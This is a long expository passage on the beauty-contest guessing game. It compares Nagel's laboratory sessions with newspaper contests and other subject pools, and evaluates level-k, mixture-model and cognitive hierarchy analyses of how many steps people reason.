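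One *Spektrum* reader ran his trial in an internet newsgroup and received 150 replies. Two thirds of their average was 14.81, within 0.1 of the magazine's target of 14.72. He sent in 14.2 and narrowly lost. Much of the close match was luck, since two samples of 150 people from the same population would often give targets more than a point apart. But his trial was still a far better predictor of the magazine's result than Nagel's laboratory sessions, where the target was 24.5.

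Other readers tried to move the average by organising groups of entrants. This happened in all three contests, and Nagel and colleagues saw more entries of 100 than they expected. They received one of the recruiting e-mails, in which an *Expansión* reader asked friends to enter 100 and pass the message on. He told them only that they would be taking part in an "economic experiment" and did not offer to share the prize. If everyone else guessed 100, he could improve his chances by choosing a higher number than he otherwise would.

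The plan required many friends, because fifty additional entries of 100 would have raised the *Expansión* average by only one point and the target by about two thirds of a point. To profit from such a small change, the organiser would have had to predict everyone else's average very accurately. Nagel and colleagues concluded that these attempts had little effect on the results, apart from the extra entries of 100.

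### A match between two newspapers

Nagel and colleagues removed all guesses above 50 from the *Financial Times* and *Spektrum* data and compared the rest. The two distributions were almost identical and showed no significant difference in a Mann-Whitney test. They concluded that two large groups of readers, from different countries and professions, had played the game in statistically indistinguishable ways.

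That conclusion depends on leaving out the high guesses. The full averages were 18.91 and 22.08, a gap nearly five times as large as chance would typically produce in samples of this size. A small difference in the share of high guesses would be enough to create it. If guesses above 50 averaged 75 and the rest averaged 16 in both contests, the share would have to be only about five percentage points larger in *Spektrum*.

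Nagel and colleagues justified removing guesses above 50 on the grounds that the worked example in the *Financial Times* may have discouraged high guesses there. But removing those guesses does not remove the example's effect on the rest of the data. If the example persuades someone to choose 20 instead of 70, it adds a guess to the data they kept. It could also move someone from 40 to 20.

The match is still impressive, because thousands of British and German readers who guessed 50 or less produced nearly the same mixture of numbers. However, Nagel and colleagues give no similar result for the third contest, in *Expansión*, which had the highest average.

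### Seventeen experiments

The other 14 experiments were much smaller. Five were laboratory sessions with 86 undergraduates, four of them Nagel's Bonn sessions with p = 2/3 and the fifth at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Four more involved 257 second-year economics students at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. The rest were the newsgroup trial, a game theory class of 54 undergraduates in Bonn, and three groups with a total of 92 economists and game theorists. Nagel and colleagues grouped the class and the 92 economists and game theorists together as "theorists", although more than a third of them were students.

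| Players | Time to decide | Share choosing the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Bonn undergraduates | About 5 minutes | None |
| Barcelona undergraduates, at home | 1 week | About 7% |
| Newspaper readers | 1 to 2 weeks | About 13% |
| Theorists | 5 minutes to 3 weeks | 20 to 40% |

The top of the range for theorists may be too low. Nagel and colleagues also report that about half the players chose the equilibrium in two of the four groups, including the game theory class.

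Choosing the equilibrium was rarely a good way to win, even among theorists. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) lists an average of 19.1 for 136 game theorists, which puts the target near 13. *Financial Times* readers had almost the same average, but newspaper readers as a whole chose the equilibrium much less often than the theorists did. Many theorists chose 0 while others guessed far above it, so groups with similar averages can contain very different mixtures of players.

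### Time, money and self-selection

Nagel and colleagues concluded that the subject pool can have an important effect on how many people choose a number near the equilibrium. But the pools in their table differed in more than training. Newspaper readers had at least a week to decide, could talk to anyone, competed for large prizes and had chosen to enter. The students in Bonn had five minutes, could not talk and competed for 20 marks.

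About half of the Bonn game theory class chose the equilibrium, compared with none of the Bonn students in Nagel's sessions. Training could explain the difference, since the class had studied games in which players eliminate dominated choices. But the conditions could also explain it, because the class had three weeks to answer instead of five minutes and its members were free to discuss the problem.

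Nagel and colleagues examined the effect of time by giving some of the Barcelona students, who knew very little game theory, a week to answer. About 7% chose the equilibrium, and the researchers took this as a sign that time has some effect. However, they were comparing these students with students in Bonn, and the Barcelona students could talk to one another.

A better comparison is between the Barcelona students who took the problem home and those who answered it in class in about five minutes. Nagel and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the guesses and estimated that 14% of the students in class and 7% of those at home had reasoned all the way to the equilibrium. *A Finite Mixture Analysis of Beauty-Contest Data Using Generalized Beta Distributions* (2010) later reanalysed the same data, allowed guesses further from 0 to count as equilibrium reasoning, and put the shares at 24%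 in class and 23% at home.

The Barcelona data can't show whether the extra week helped. Neither pair of figures suggests that it did, but the two analyses report the group sizes of 138 and 119 students the opposite way round, so one of them may have swapped the labels. If the mistake is in the earlier analysis, its estimates would become 7% in class and 14% at home, which would suggest that extra time helped.

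Trained players, at least, do not seem to need a week to find the equilibrium. One of the groups in which about half the players chose it consisted of economists and game theorists who played on the spot. They had probably seen similar problems before, and they knew they were playing against colleagues. The 2010 analysis suggests that confidence in the other players may strengthen the effect of training.

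The newspapers' large prizes are a less likely explanation for the low guesses, because the average reward for taking part was smaller than in the laboratory. *Expansión* offered $800 and had 3,696 entrants, an average of about 22 cents each, and the figure for *Spektrum* is the same. Nagel's students competed for about $13 per round in groups of around 16, or roughly 80 cents each. Readers may still have focused more on the size of the prize than on their chances of winning it.

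Direct tests suggest that money has some effect. Camerer (1997), in *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory*, reports that quadrupling a $20 prize moved guesses only slightly closer to the equilibrium. Camerer, Ho and Chong compare stakes of $1 and $4 per person per round in a version of the game with an equilibrium of 72. The average guess was 54.8 for $1 and 61.0 for $4, although only 14 people played for $4.

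Self-selection probably mattered more. Most people who saw the contests did not enter, and those who did were probably more interested in puzzles, or better at them. The number of entries per copy sold gives a rough idea of how selective each contest was:

| | Copies sold per issue | Entries per 100 copies | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Financial Times* | 391,000 | 0.4 | 18.91 |
| *Spektrum* | about 120,000 | 2.3 | 22.08 |
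| *Expansión* | 40,000 | 9.2 | 25.47 |

The average guess was lower in contests that a smaller share of readers entered. Self-selection would produce this pattern, but there were only three contests, and the figures are not fully comparable. The *Financial Times* sold copies around the world but accepted entries only from the UK, while *Expansión* advertised its contest on the front page and printed the rules on four days. The worked example could also explain why the *Financial Times* had the lowest average.

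An entrant who realises that her rivals like puzzles should guess lower, even if she reasons no further than a student in Bonn. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) considers whether people guess lower in a large crowd because they can see less of how the others reason. Using a mathematical model in which Nagel's small groups have full visibility, the paper finds that differences in visibility could explain little of the gap between her students' guesses and those of the newspaper readers.

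### The same game with different people

To learn what the people themselves contribute, researchers need to give different groups the same game under similar conditions. Camerer collected guesses from many groups, most of whom played a single round for a prize of $20:

| Group | People | Average | Median | Chose 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech students | 27 | 21.9 | 23 | 7% |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 24.4 | 8% |
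| Economics PhDs | 16 | 27.4 | 30 | 13% |
| US high school students | 52 | 32.5 | 28 | 4% |
| Company heads on Caltech's board | 20 | 37.8 | 36.5 | 10% |
| Wharton students | 35 | 37.9 | 35 | 0% |
| UCLA students | 28 | 42.3 | 40.5 | 0% |
| All Caltech trustees | 73 | 42.6 | 40 | 3% |
| Singapore students | 98 | 46.1 | 50 | 2% |

Not everyone played under the same conditions. The Singapore students, for example, played in groups of seven over ten rounds, and the table gives only their first guesses. Their multiplier was 0.7, which raises the level-1 guess only from 33.3 to 35 and cannot explain an average of 46.

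The averages for Caltech and UCLA students differed by about 20 points, more than those for Nagel's students and the *Financial Times* readers, although Camerer was struck by how similar the averages were. Both groups were undergraduates in the Los Angeles area, so neither age nor professional experience is likely to explain the gap. Caltech's students were exceptionally good at mathematics. In one entering class, the median score on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, was 800, the maximum.

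Success in business seems to matter less. The company heads guessed about the same as the Wharton students and Nagel's students. Camerer, Ho and Chong also list an average of 37.0 for 33 high-functioning 80-year-olds, less than a point below the company heads.

Some of the groups are too small to rank reliably. The average for the 16 economists has a standard error of almost five points, so they may not really have differed from the high school students. In each of the three professional groups, the percentage who chose 0 represents two people. Camerer's table also gives 3% for Nagel's German students, or two people out of 67, although Nagel reported that none of them chose 0.

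Camerer, Ho and Chong provide a better comparison, between students at Caltech and students at Pasadena City College, a nearby community college. At each college, 24 students played in groups of three and 24 played in pairs:

| | Average in threes | Average in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 21.5 | 21.7 |
| Pasadena City College | 47.5 | 54.2 |

In groups of three, a Caltech student might guess low because she expects her clever classmates to do the same. In pairs, her expectations don't matter, because a guess of 0 can't lose to any other guess. A student who fully understood the two-person game would never need to guess 54. The gap in pairs therefore suggests that Caltech students understood the game better, or at least put more effort into it.

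Student samples can differ even when researchers repeat an experiment closely. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* used Burchardi and Penczynski's procedure with 72 new participants. Their beliefs about how players who do not reason strategically would guess were similar to those in the original experiment, but their own choices differed. The 11 people whom the researchers clearly identified as level 0 suggested an average of 49.8, compared with 62.4 for the 17 level-0 players in the original, though both groups are small.

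### A game theory course and the chess players

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein gave the game to undergraduates early in a game theory course in 1998, before they had discussed it in class. They played without a money prize. The winning number was 18, and 20% of the students chose 1, which was the lowest number allowed and the equilibrium (Rubinstein 1999, *Experience from a Course in Game Theory*).

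Rubinstein attributed the low result to that 20%, and the arithmetic supports this. The winning number was two thirds of the average, rounded down to a whole number, so the average was between 27 and 28.5. If a fifth of the class chose 1, the others must have averaged about 34, close to the average for Nagel's students in Bonn. The equilibrium choices therefore account for most of the difference between this class and Nagel's students, which was not the case for the newspaper readers.

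The chess players of 2009 entered under conditions much more like those of the newspaper contests. More than 6,000 people chose to enter online. But their average was 32.2, far above the newspaper averages and only about four points below the average for Nagel's students. The target was 21.5, close to the level-2 guess. Two of the three winners said they had expected most people to choose about 33 and had taken two thirds of that. The third had asked various groups, including mathematics classes, to play the game before entering.

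An earlier experiment by Palacios-Huerta and Volij gave Bühren and Frank some reason to think that strong chess players might do better. Grandmasters in that experiment had always chosen the equilibrium in a different game, in which most people do not. In the guessing game, however, the 28 grandmasters averaged 33.0, slightly more than the other players. Across all players, guesses fell by only about one point for every additional 200 points of Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength.

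A grandmaster might have seen that the solution was 0 and guessed 33 because she doubted that the others would see it. If the grandmasters had been especially good at predicting other people, their guesses should have been unusually close to the target, but Bühren and Frank did not find this. Stronger players came closer on average, but only by about one point for every 333 rating points. In a second round, players knew the first target and competed only against people with similar ratings. The stronger players lowered their guesses less than the others did.

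Given these results, volunteering and having more time are probably not enough to produce averages as low as the newspapers'. The online setting may matter too. Bühren and Frank mention an online experiment that Rubinstein published in 2007, with a target of 24.13 and therefore an average of about 36. But the *Spektrum* reader's newsgroup averaged 22, so playing online does not always lead to high guesses. The medium may matter less than who sees the invitation and who finds it interesting enough to answer.

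### From the laboratory to the field

Experimental economists use "parallelism" to mean the assumption that behaviour in the laboratory follows the same patterns as behaviour outside it. Nagel and colleagues concluded that their results had "vindicated" this assumption for iterated reasoning in the guessing game. They also warned that the share of people at each level depends on the subject pool, and advised experimenters to be cautious about applying their results to the wider world.

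The evidence for the first conclusion is strong as far as the peaks are concerned. Guesses clustered near 33 and 22 among students who had five minutes and readers who had two weeks, and in contests with different languages, prizes and instructions. The clusters Nagel found in Bonn reappeared in three newspapers' contests, so they probably didn't depend on something peculiar to her classroom.

But the newspaper contests were unusual field experiments, because entrants played the same abstract game as the laboratory subjects and most of them probably enjoyed puzzles. The contests show that the pattern does not depend on student subjects or laboratory supervision, but they cannot show that investors or companies reason in the same steps on less clearly defined problems.

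The laboratory results were a poor guide to the winning number even within the game. A reader who knew Nagel's results and expected other readers to behave like her students would have entered about 24.5, which was 7.5 to 12 points too high. The level-2 guess of 22.2, which had done well in Bonn, was also too high in all three contests, while the level-3 guess of 14.8 was within about two points of every target. Among the chess players, level 2 was again a better choice than level 3.

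The best guess can differ just as much between groups at the same university. It was just below 30 against Caltech's trustees and near 15 against its students.

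## Estimating levels from the guesses

Nagel used theory to set the centres of her intervals. Nagel and colleagues later described this as a drawback, since the method assumes the positions of the clusters instead of estimating them. If her students with p = 2/3 had clustered around 35 and 24, most of those guesses would still have fallen in her intervals of 30–37 and 20–25.

Fixed intervals also place each guess either inside a level or outside it. Nagel counted 30 as level 1 and left 29 in a gap between levels, although a student could have reached either number by much the same reasoning. Later researchers used mixture models, which give each guess a probability of coming from each level. Such models can also estimate the centre of each level from the data, but the first ones for the guessing game did this only to a small extent.

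### Centres tied to the theory

Stahl kept Nagel's centres when he fitted his learning model to her sessions. Each level is a bell curve, cut off at 0 and 100, and in the first round with p = 2/3 the curves are centred on 50, 33.33, 22.22 and 14.81. The data determine only how wide the curves are and how many students belong to each. Above level 0, the width follows a rule:

standard deviation = s + r × θ × centre, where θ = (1 − p) / (1 + p)

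With p = 2/3, θ is 0.2. The number 26.67 is a fifth below 33.33 and a fifth above 22.22, so if r is 1 and s is 0, the point between two neighbouring levels lies one standard deviation from each. Stahl estimated r at 0.95 and s at 0.14. This gives standard deviations of about 6.4 for level 1 and 4.3 for level 2, so the curves overlap a good deal. A guess of 27 is about one standard deviation from both centres, so it can't be assigned to either level with any confidence.

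Stahl also estimated the shares separately for the two multipliers:

| Initial leaning | p = 1/2 (48 students) | p = 2/3 (67 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 32% | 52% |
| Level 1 | 19% | 22% |
| Level 2 | 38% | 20% |
| Level 3 | 6% | 1% |
| Random in every round | 6% | 5% |

If levels measured a fixed ability, students from the same university should have had similar shares at each level with either multiplier. The shares differed, but the samples were small. The 20-point gap at level 0 is only about 1.4 times its standard error, judging by the standard errors for all 115 students together, so chance could have produced it. Halving a number is also easier than taking two thirds of it, which may be why more students took a second step with p = 1/2. When Stahl added a fourth level to the model, its estimated share was zero.

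Ho, Camerer and Weigelt estimated the mean and spread of level 0 from the guesses, then used them to derive the mean and spread of every higher level. If level 0 averaged 60 with p = 2/3, for example, level 1 would be centred on 40 and level 2 on 26.7. A different estimate for level 0 would shift all the centres, but the ratio between one centre and the next is fixed.

Nagel and colleagues objected that the model's results depend heavily on what it assumes about players' opinions of one another, and that nothing guarantees that the spread of level-2 guesses follows from the spread of level-0 guesses. Neither this model nor Stahl's can show whether guesses cluster at 33 and 22, because both assume the spacing of the clusters.

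### A mixture with free centres

Nagel and colleagues therefore fitted a mixture model that left the centres and widths of levels 1, 2 and 3 free. They applied it to their 17 experiments, sorted into six groups of players. The model has five components:

density(x) = π₀ / 100 + π₁f₁(x) + π₂f₂(x) + π₃f₃(x) + πₑfₑ(x)

The π's are the shares of the components and add up to 1. Level 0 is a uniform distribution from 0 to 100. Levels 1 to 3 are bell curves. The last component, fₑ, stands for players who reason all the way to the equilibrium, and it is a bell curve cut off at 0. Nagel and colleagues fixed its centre at 1 and its standard deviation at 5 because the estimates were unstable in the smaller groups.

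The difficulty in fitting such a model is that nobody knows which component a guess came from. If the researchers knew, they could simply average the guesses at each level. If they knew the centres, widths and shares, they could work out how likely each guess was to come from each level. The expectation-maximisation algorithm alternates between these two problems:

1. Start with provisional centres, widths and shares.
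2. For each guess, multiply each component's share by the height of its curve at that number. Divide each result by their total to get the probability that the guess came from that component.
3. Average these probabilities over all guesses to get new shares. Use them as weights to calculate new centres and widths.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

With the final estimates for the newspaper readers, step 2 gives these probabilities:

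| Guess | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 65% | 32% | 3% | 0% |
| 33 | 6% | 91% | 2% | 0% |
| 30 | 36% | 1% | 64% | 0% |
| 22 | 11% | 0% | 88% | 1% |

Nagel would have counted both 30 and 36 as level 1, but in the mixture model 30 most likely belongs to level 2 and 36 to level 0. So many readers entered 33 or a number very close to it that the level-1 curve has a standard deviation of only 0.94, compared with 4.0 for level 2. "Level 1" in this model therefore means little more than naming 33 or 34. A reader who expects the others to average 45 and takes one step from there names 30 and ends up in level 2.

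The estimated centres are close to the theoretical ones:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 33.33 | 22.22 | 14.81 |
| Newspaper readers (7,889) | 33.51 | 22.90 | 13.48 |
| Laboratory students (86) | 35.31 | 23.60 | 14.53 |
| Theorists (146) | 37.83 | 21.78 | 14.82 |
| All groups, with common centres | 33.45 | 22.56 | 13.48 |

This is better evidence for the levels than Nagel's count, because the model did not force the centres towards these numbers. The agreement is most convincing for the newspaper readers. Among the theorists, the level-1 curve is hardly a cluster, since it has a standard deviation of 9.5 and accounts for only about 25 people.

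However, a bell curve centred near the guess a level predicts does not prove that people reasoned at that level. When Nagel and colleagues added another bell curve, its centre averaged 10.14, close to the level-4 guess of 9.88, but they found no reader whose comments described stopping after four steps. The extra curve also caused problems in fitting the model to the theorists' guesses, which suggests that it was one component too many. The uniform distribution does seem necessary, since the fit became significantly worse without it.

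### Why the largest sample rejects the exact values

Nagel and colleagues tested whether the centre of level 1 is exactly 33.33, as the theory predicts. They rejected this at the 1% level for the newspaper readers, the largest sample, but could not reject it for the Barcelona students who played in class, whose centre was 33.41.

The test divides the gap between estimate and theory by the standard error, which shrinks as the sample grows. The newspaper readers' centre was 0.18 too high, and with a standard error of about 0.05 this gives a t-value of 3.76, far above the usual threshold of about 2. The standard error for the class was about 0.26, so the same gap would have given a t-value of only 0.7. With nearly 8,000 guesses, the test can detect a difference too small to matter to anyone playing the game.

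The theoretical level-1 value of 33.33 is not exactly right for these contests. *Financial Times* readers could enter only whole numbers, so none could guess 33.33. *Expansión* asked for numbers from 1 to 100, so the midpoint was 50.5 and the level-1 guess was 33.67. Nearly half of the newspaper entries came from *Expansión*. If all its readers started from 50.5 and everyone else from 50, the average level-1 guess would be 33.49, very close to the estimate of 33.51. Many *Expansión* readers probably started from 50, but a discrepancy this small needs no deeper explanation.

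Sample size is a less convincing explanation for the level-3 estimate, whose centre is 1.33 below the theoretical value, more than a quarter of the distance to level 4. The curve is also wide enough to cover most guesses from about 8 to 19, a range that includes the targets in all three contests. It must therefore include readers who reached a good number in other ways, for example by trying the game on their friends.

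### The shares, and a second set of curves

Nagel and colleagues published the full mixture analysis in their 1999 working paper. A later re-analysis, *A Finite Mixture Analysis of Beauty-Contest Data Using Generalized Beta Distributions*, cites only two footnotes in the 2002 article for this analysis. It replaced the bell curves with beta distributions, which have a limited range and can be asymmetric. Each curve above level 0 is 20 points wide. Level 1 runs from 23.33 to 43.33, level 2 from 12.22 to 32.22, and the equilibrium component from 0 to 20. The width is 20 because newspaper readers whose comments described a particular level seldom guessed more than 10 points from its theoretical value.

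The centres are therefore free only within these ranges. For the newspaper readers they came out at 33.36 and 22.80, close to both the theory and the earlier estimates. The shares were less stable:

| Group | Curves | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory students | Normal | 34% | 38% | 18% | 10% | 0% |
| | Beta | 50% | 21% | 25% | none | 4% |
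| Newspaper readers | Normal | 27% | 11% | 23% | 12% | 27% |
| | Beta | 30% | 9% | 22% | none | 39% |
| Theorists | Normal | 11% | 17% | 10% | 8% | 55% |
| | Beta | 21% | 8% | 9% | none | 62% |

The estimated share of students at each level depends on the curves that the statistician chooses. For the same 86 guesses from laboratory students, the analysis with normal curves puts 38% at level 1, and the analysis with beta curves puts 21% there. The normal curve for level 1 has a standard deviation of 6.5 in this group and takes in many guesses near 40. The beta curve is much narrower, so most of those guesses count as level 0. The combined share of levels 1 and 2 changes less, from 56% with normal curves to 46% with beta curves. Stahl's estimate of the combined share for the Bonn students with p = 2/3 was 42%. All three figures are compatible with Nagel's finding that almost half of her students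 were at level 1 or 2.

The differences between subject pools are much larger than these disagreements. With either set of curves, the equilibrium component includes hardly any laboratory students but more than half of the theorists. In the beta analysis, the standard errors of these two shares are 3 and 6 percentage points. Both analyses clearly reject the hypothesis that all groups have the same shares.

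The beta curves fit the newspaper data far better, even with one fewer component, and adding a separate level 3 did not improve the fit. The re-analysis goes too far in concluding that most players who reach level 3 go on to the equilibrium, because its equilibrium component extends to 20 and so also covers the level-3 guess of 14.81. That component's 39% share of newspaper readers equals the combined share of level 3 and the equilibrium in the earlier model. Only about 13% of readers chose the equilibrium, so two thirds of the component is people who guessed higher.

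Level 0 is just as mixed, because it includes both people who picked a favourite number and anyone whose reasoning led to a number far from the other curves. The estimated level-0 share among newspaper readers, about 30%, is close to the third of participants who did not reason strategically according to Burchardi and Penczynski. They based their figure on written accounts, so it does not depend on the shape of any curve. But they studied different people, and the agreement may be a coincidence.

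In most of the groups, guesses were more scattered at higher levels. Among newspaper readers, the standard deviation was 0.4 at level 1, 4.2 at level 2 and 6.5 in the equilibrium component. Stahl and Ho and colleagues had assumed the opposite in their models. The re-analysis suggests that people who think further become more aware of how complicated the game is, and so expect more varied guesses from others. A simpler explanation for the narrow spread at level 1 is that two thirds of 50 is easy to calculate and has one obvious answer, whereas a reader who continues to 22 can round at both steps.

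The re-analysis also compared models in which players start from 50 and from 100, using the Akaike information criterion, which scores how well a model fits the data with a penalty for each additional parameter. The model starting from 50 scored better in every group. The difference was 231 points for the newspaper readers but only 3.9 for the laboratory students, so the students' guesses alone provide little support for 50 on this measure.

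### Players who expect a mix of levels

A level-2 player in all these models believes that everyone else takes exactly one step, which is an unrealistic belief about a group of people. Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed the cognitive hierarchy model as an alternative. Its players also think that nobody reasons as far as they do, but they expect a mixture of all the lower levels, in their true relative proportions.

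The model assumes that the levels follow a Poisson distribution, in which the share of players at level k is

f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

The single parameter τ is the average number of steps of reasoning. The share of players at level k is τ/k times the share at level k − 1, so high levels are rare. Across 24 sets of guessing-game data, the median estimate of τ was 1.61.

With this value, 20% of players are at level 0 and 32% at level 1. A level-2 player knows about both groups but about nobody above them. She therefore thinks that 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.32), or 38%, of the others are at level 0 and 62% are at level 1. With p = 2/3, she expects an average of

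0.38 × 50 + 0.62 × 33.33 = 39.7

and guesses two thirds of that, about 26.5, instead of 22.2. The same calculation for the higher levels gives:

| Level | Share of players | Guess, cognitive hierarchy | Guess, level-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 32% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 26% | 26.5 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 14% | 23.6 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 6% | 22.4 | 9.9 |

However far a player reasons, she never guesses below about 21.8. At that point she has an accurate picture of the whole group and guesses two thirds of its average of 32.6. This is a more sensible account of clever players than a model in which each extra step of reasoning takes them further from the winning guess. It also explains why groups average around 30 without assuming that everyone stops reasoning early. But with this value of τ, the model can't explain the hundreds of people who guessed 0 in the newspaper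 experiments.

It also puts the second cluster in the wrong place. If a quarter of players guessed 26.5, there should be a peak there, but 26.5 is in one of the gaps that Nagel's students tended to avoid. With p = 1/2, level 2 would guess 17.3, which is in another gap. In the mixture model with free centres, the newspaper readers' second cluster is at 22.9. Players at level 3 and above could account for some of the guesses near 22, since the cognitive hierarchy model puts all of them between 21.8 and 23.6. A person who guesses 22 would then have taken about four steps rather than two.

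The positions of the peaks therefore favour the simpler level-k model. The cognitive hierarchy model has the advantage that it describes a population with only one number, and Camerer, Ho and Chong found that an average of 1.5 steps fits data from many other games. The two models are difficult to compare formally by likelihood, because the cognitive hierarchy model predicts an exact guess for each level above 0 and does not allow for error.

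### Do the guesses change with p as they should?

All these models are based on the assumption that people reason in steps, and are used to estimate how many steps they take. Hahn, Goswami and Mela (2015), in *A Bayesian Hierarchical Model for Inferring Player Strategy Types*, asked how many people could be reasoning in steps at all. A single guess can't answer this, because almost any number can be reached from some starting point in some number of steps. They therefore had each person make six guesses, with p equal to 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, and gave no results between guesses.

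Step reasoning implies a particular relationship between these guesses. With p = 1, a player should name the average she expects from people who don't reason at all, and with p = 0 she should name 0. In between, her guesses should rise with p along a straight line or a curve that gets steeper:

| p | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 50 |
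| Level 2 | 4.5 | 8 | 12.5 | 18 | 24.5 | 50 |
| Adding 5 each time | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 |

The last row fails the test because its line flattens. The guesses rise by 5 for each 0.1 increase in p up to p = 0.7, and then by only 5 over the remaining 0.3. The test allows players to start from any number, not just 50, and to expect any mixture of lower levels, so it also covers the cognitive hierarchy model.

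The participants were 106 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each received $0.25, and the winner of each game received $50. Guesses rose with p for 72% of participants but followed a strictly steepening curve for only 10%. To allow for slips, Hahn and colleagues fitted a flexible curve to each person's guesses. They estimated that about 26% of players could be using step reasoning, down from their prior expectation of 56%. They regard the estimate as an upper bound because guesses can have the right shape for other reasons.

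The 26% estimate is less clearly an upper bound for level-1 players. Their guesses lie on a straight line, which is the border between steepening and flattening curves, so a small error in either direction can determine whether they count as compatible with step reasoning. Hahn and colleagues report that many of the fitted curves were nearly straight, and that nearly a quarter of the players had a probability between 40% and 60% of being compatible with step reasoning. If all of these players were level 1, the total would rise from 26% to about 38%. Hahn and colleagues compare their result with an experiment by Coricelli and Nagel in which 7 of 20 people took more than one step, a count that also excludes level 1.

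The instructions probably lowered the figure as well. Many players copied the example guesses in the instruction video for p = 0.3 and p = 0.4, and some seem to have continued by adding a fixed amount each time. Hahn and colleagues argue that this should not affect their main conclusion because everyone saw the same video. But a misleading example can still reduce step reasoning across the whole sample.

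Effort and ability mattered too. The 34% of participants who solved a short algebra puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball were 20 percentage points more likely than the rest to be compatible with step reasoning, and each extra minute spent on the games added about 4 points. The estimate may therefore be too low for university students competing for 20 marks. Even so, it seriously challenges the mixture models, which would sort these workers' guesses into levels even if the workers had taken no steps.

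### Giving each person many games

Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) offer the best reply to this doubt in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*. Each player in their games had a multiplier of 0.5, 0.7, 1.3 or 1.5, and earned more the closer her guess came to that multiplier times the other player's guess.

Suppose that Anna may choose from 100 to 500 and has a multiplier of 0.7, while Ben may choose from 300 to 900 and has a multiplier of 1.3. The rules predict different guesses for Anna:

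| Rule | Anna's reasoning | Her guess |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Ben averages 600, the middle of his range | 420 |
| Level 2 | Ben expects 300 from her and names 390 | 273 |
| Level 3 | Ben expects 420 from her and names 546 | 382 |
| Eliminate once, then best reply | Ben never goes above 650, so he averages 475 | 332.5 |
| Equilibrium | Ben names 300, his lower limit | 210 |

In Nagel's game, level 2 and the rule of eliminating dominated guesses once and then giving a best reply both lead to 22.22, but here they lead to guesses almost 60 points apart. With hundreds of permitted numbers, a player who matches one rule to within half a point in game after game is almost certainly following it. Forty percent of the subjects matched level 1, 2 or 3 this closely in at least seven games.

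This shows that some people reason in steps, but Costa-Gomes and Crawford could not classify 33 of their 88 subjects, even with a statistical model that allowed for errors. Their procedure may also have encouraged step reasoning. Before the games, subjects read long instructions and had to pass a test in which they calculated best replies for themselves and their opponents.

Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, used six of these games with shorter instructions and no such test. Their 116 Ohio State University students matched the level-k model's exact predictions much less often. In one variation, they changed the payoffs so that one guess was best whatever the opponent did. Very few players chose it, and the guesses as a whole did not change significantly, which suggests that most of these students were not working out best replies.

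The experiment was mainly meant to test whether a person's level carries over from one game to another. To do this, Georganas and colleagues also designed four "undercutting games". In one of them, two players each choose a number from 1 to 7. A player wins $10 from her opponent if the opponent names 4 or lower and she names one less, or if the opponent names a number above 4 and she names 4. A level-1 player names 4, a level-2 player names 3, a level-3 player names 2, and players at every higher level name 1, so each choice indicates a level.

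In the undercutting games, players' levels were moderately persistent, and a player who ranked above another in one game tended to do so in the next. In the two-person guessing games, neither players' levels nor their ranking persisted. Georganas and colleagues conclude that reasoning in levels is one of several rules of thumb, and that only some games and instructions trigger it.

Part of the instability may come from measurement. Each player was assigned a level in each game from a single guess, so a person who always reasons the same way but makes large errors would seem to jump between levels. Levels have been more stable in other experiments. Georganas and colleagues mention a set of 22 matrix games in which people's average level in the first half explained 37% of the variation in the second half, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.6. Averaging over many games removes much of the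 error that affects a single guess.

The students also took five short tests, including general intelligence questions and a test of memory for strings of digits. The scores generally did not predict the students' levels, though they should have if levels reflected a lasting ability. The exception was that level-1 play was weakly linked to poor short-term memory. In Gill and Prowse's experiment, by contrast, students with higher scores on the Raven test reached the equilibrium far more often, but those students had ten rounds to learn.

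These results limit what one can infer from the shares in a mixture model. A 25% share at level 2 means that about a quarter of the guesses in that game looked like level-2 guesses, not that a quarter of the players would take two steps in any game. Nagel's students each played with only one value of p, so nobody can check whether those who guessed 22 when p was 2/3 would have guessed 12.5 if p had been 1/2.

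## Limited reasoning or doubt about the other players

A student who guesses 22 when p is 2/3 may have reasoned as far as she can. Or she may have worked out that everyone names 0 in equilibrium, but guessed 22 because she expects her classmates to name numbers near 33.

Suppose a player can take at most c steps of reasoning and expects the others to take b steps. Her best reply is to go one step further than they do, if she can, so she plays at level c or level b + 1, whichever is lower. If b = 1, she guesses 22.22 whether c is 2, 10 or unlimited. A first-round guess depends on both c and b, so Nagel could not have separated them by having more students play under the same rules.

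Grosskopf and Nagel (2007), in *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?*, split the second explanation into two kinds of doubt. A player may doubt that the others are rational, or she may think they are all perfectly rational but suspect that they doubt one another, which would also keep their guesses above 0. In a large group, either doubt is a good reason to guess above 0.

### A game in which doubt is no reason to avoid 0

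With only two players, the lower number always wins if p is below 1. Call the two numbers a and b, with a lower than b. The target is

p × (a + b) / 2

and since p is less than 1, this is below (a + b) / 2, the point halfway between the two numbers. Any target below the halfway point is closer to a than to b, so a wins. If the players name 30 and 90 with p = 2/3, the average is 60 and the target is 40, which is 10 away from the lower number and 50 away from the higher one.

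A player who names 0 therefore wins against every positive number and splits the prize if her opponent also names 0. No other choice is as safe, because any positive number loses to a lower one. She can choose 0 without any belief about her opponent's intelligence or her opponent's opinion of her. If people guess above 0 in large groups only because they doubt the other players' reasoning, they should switch to 0 when they play in pairs.

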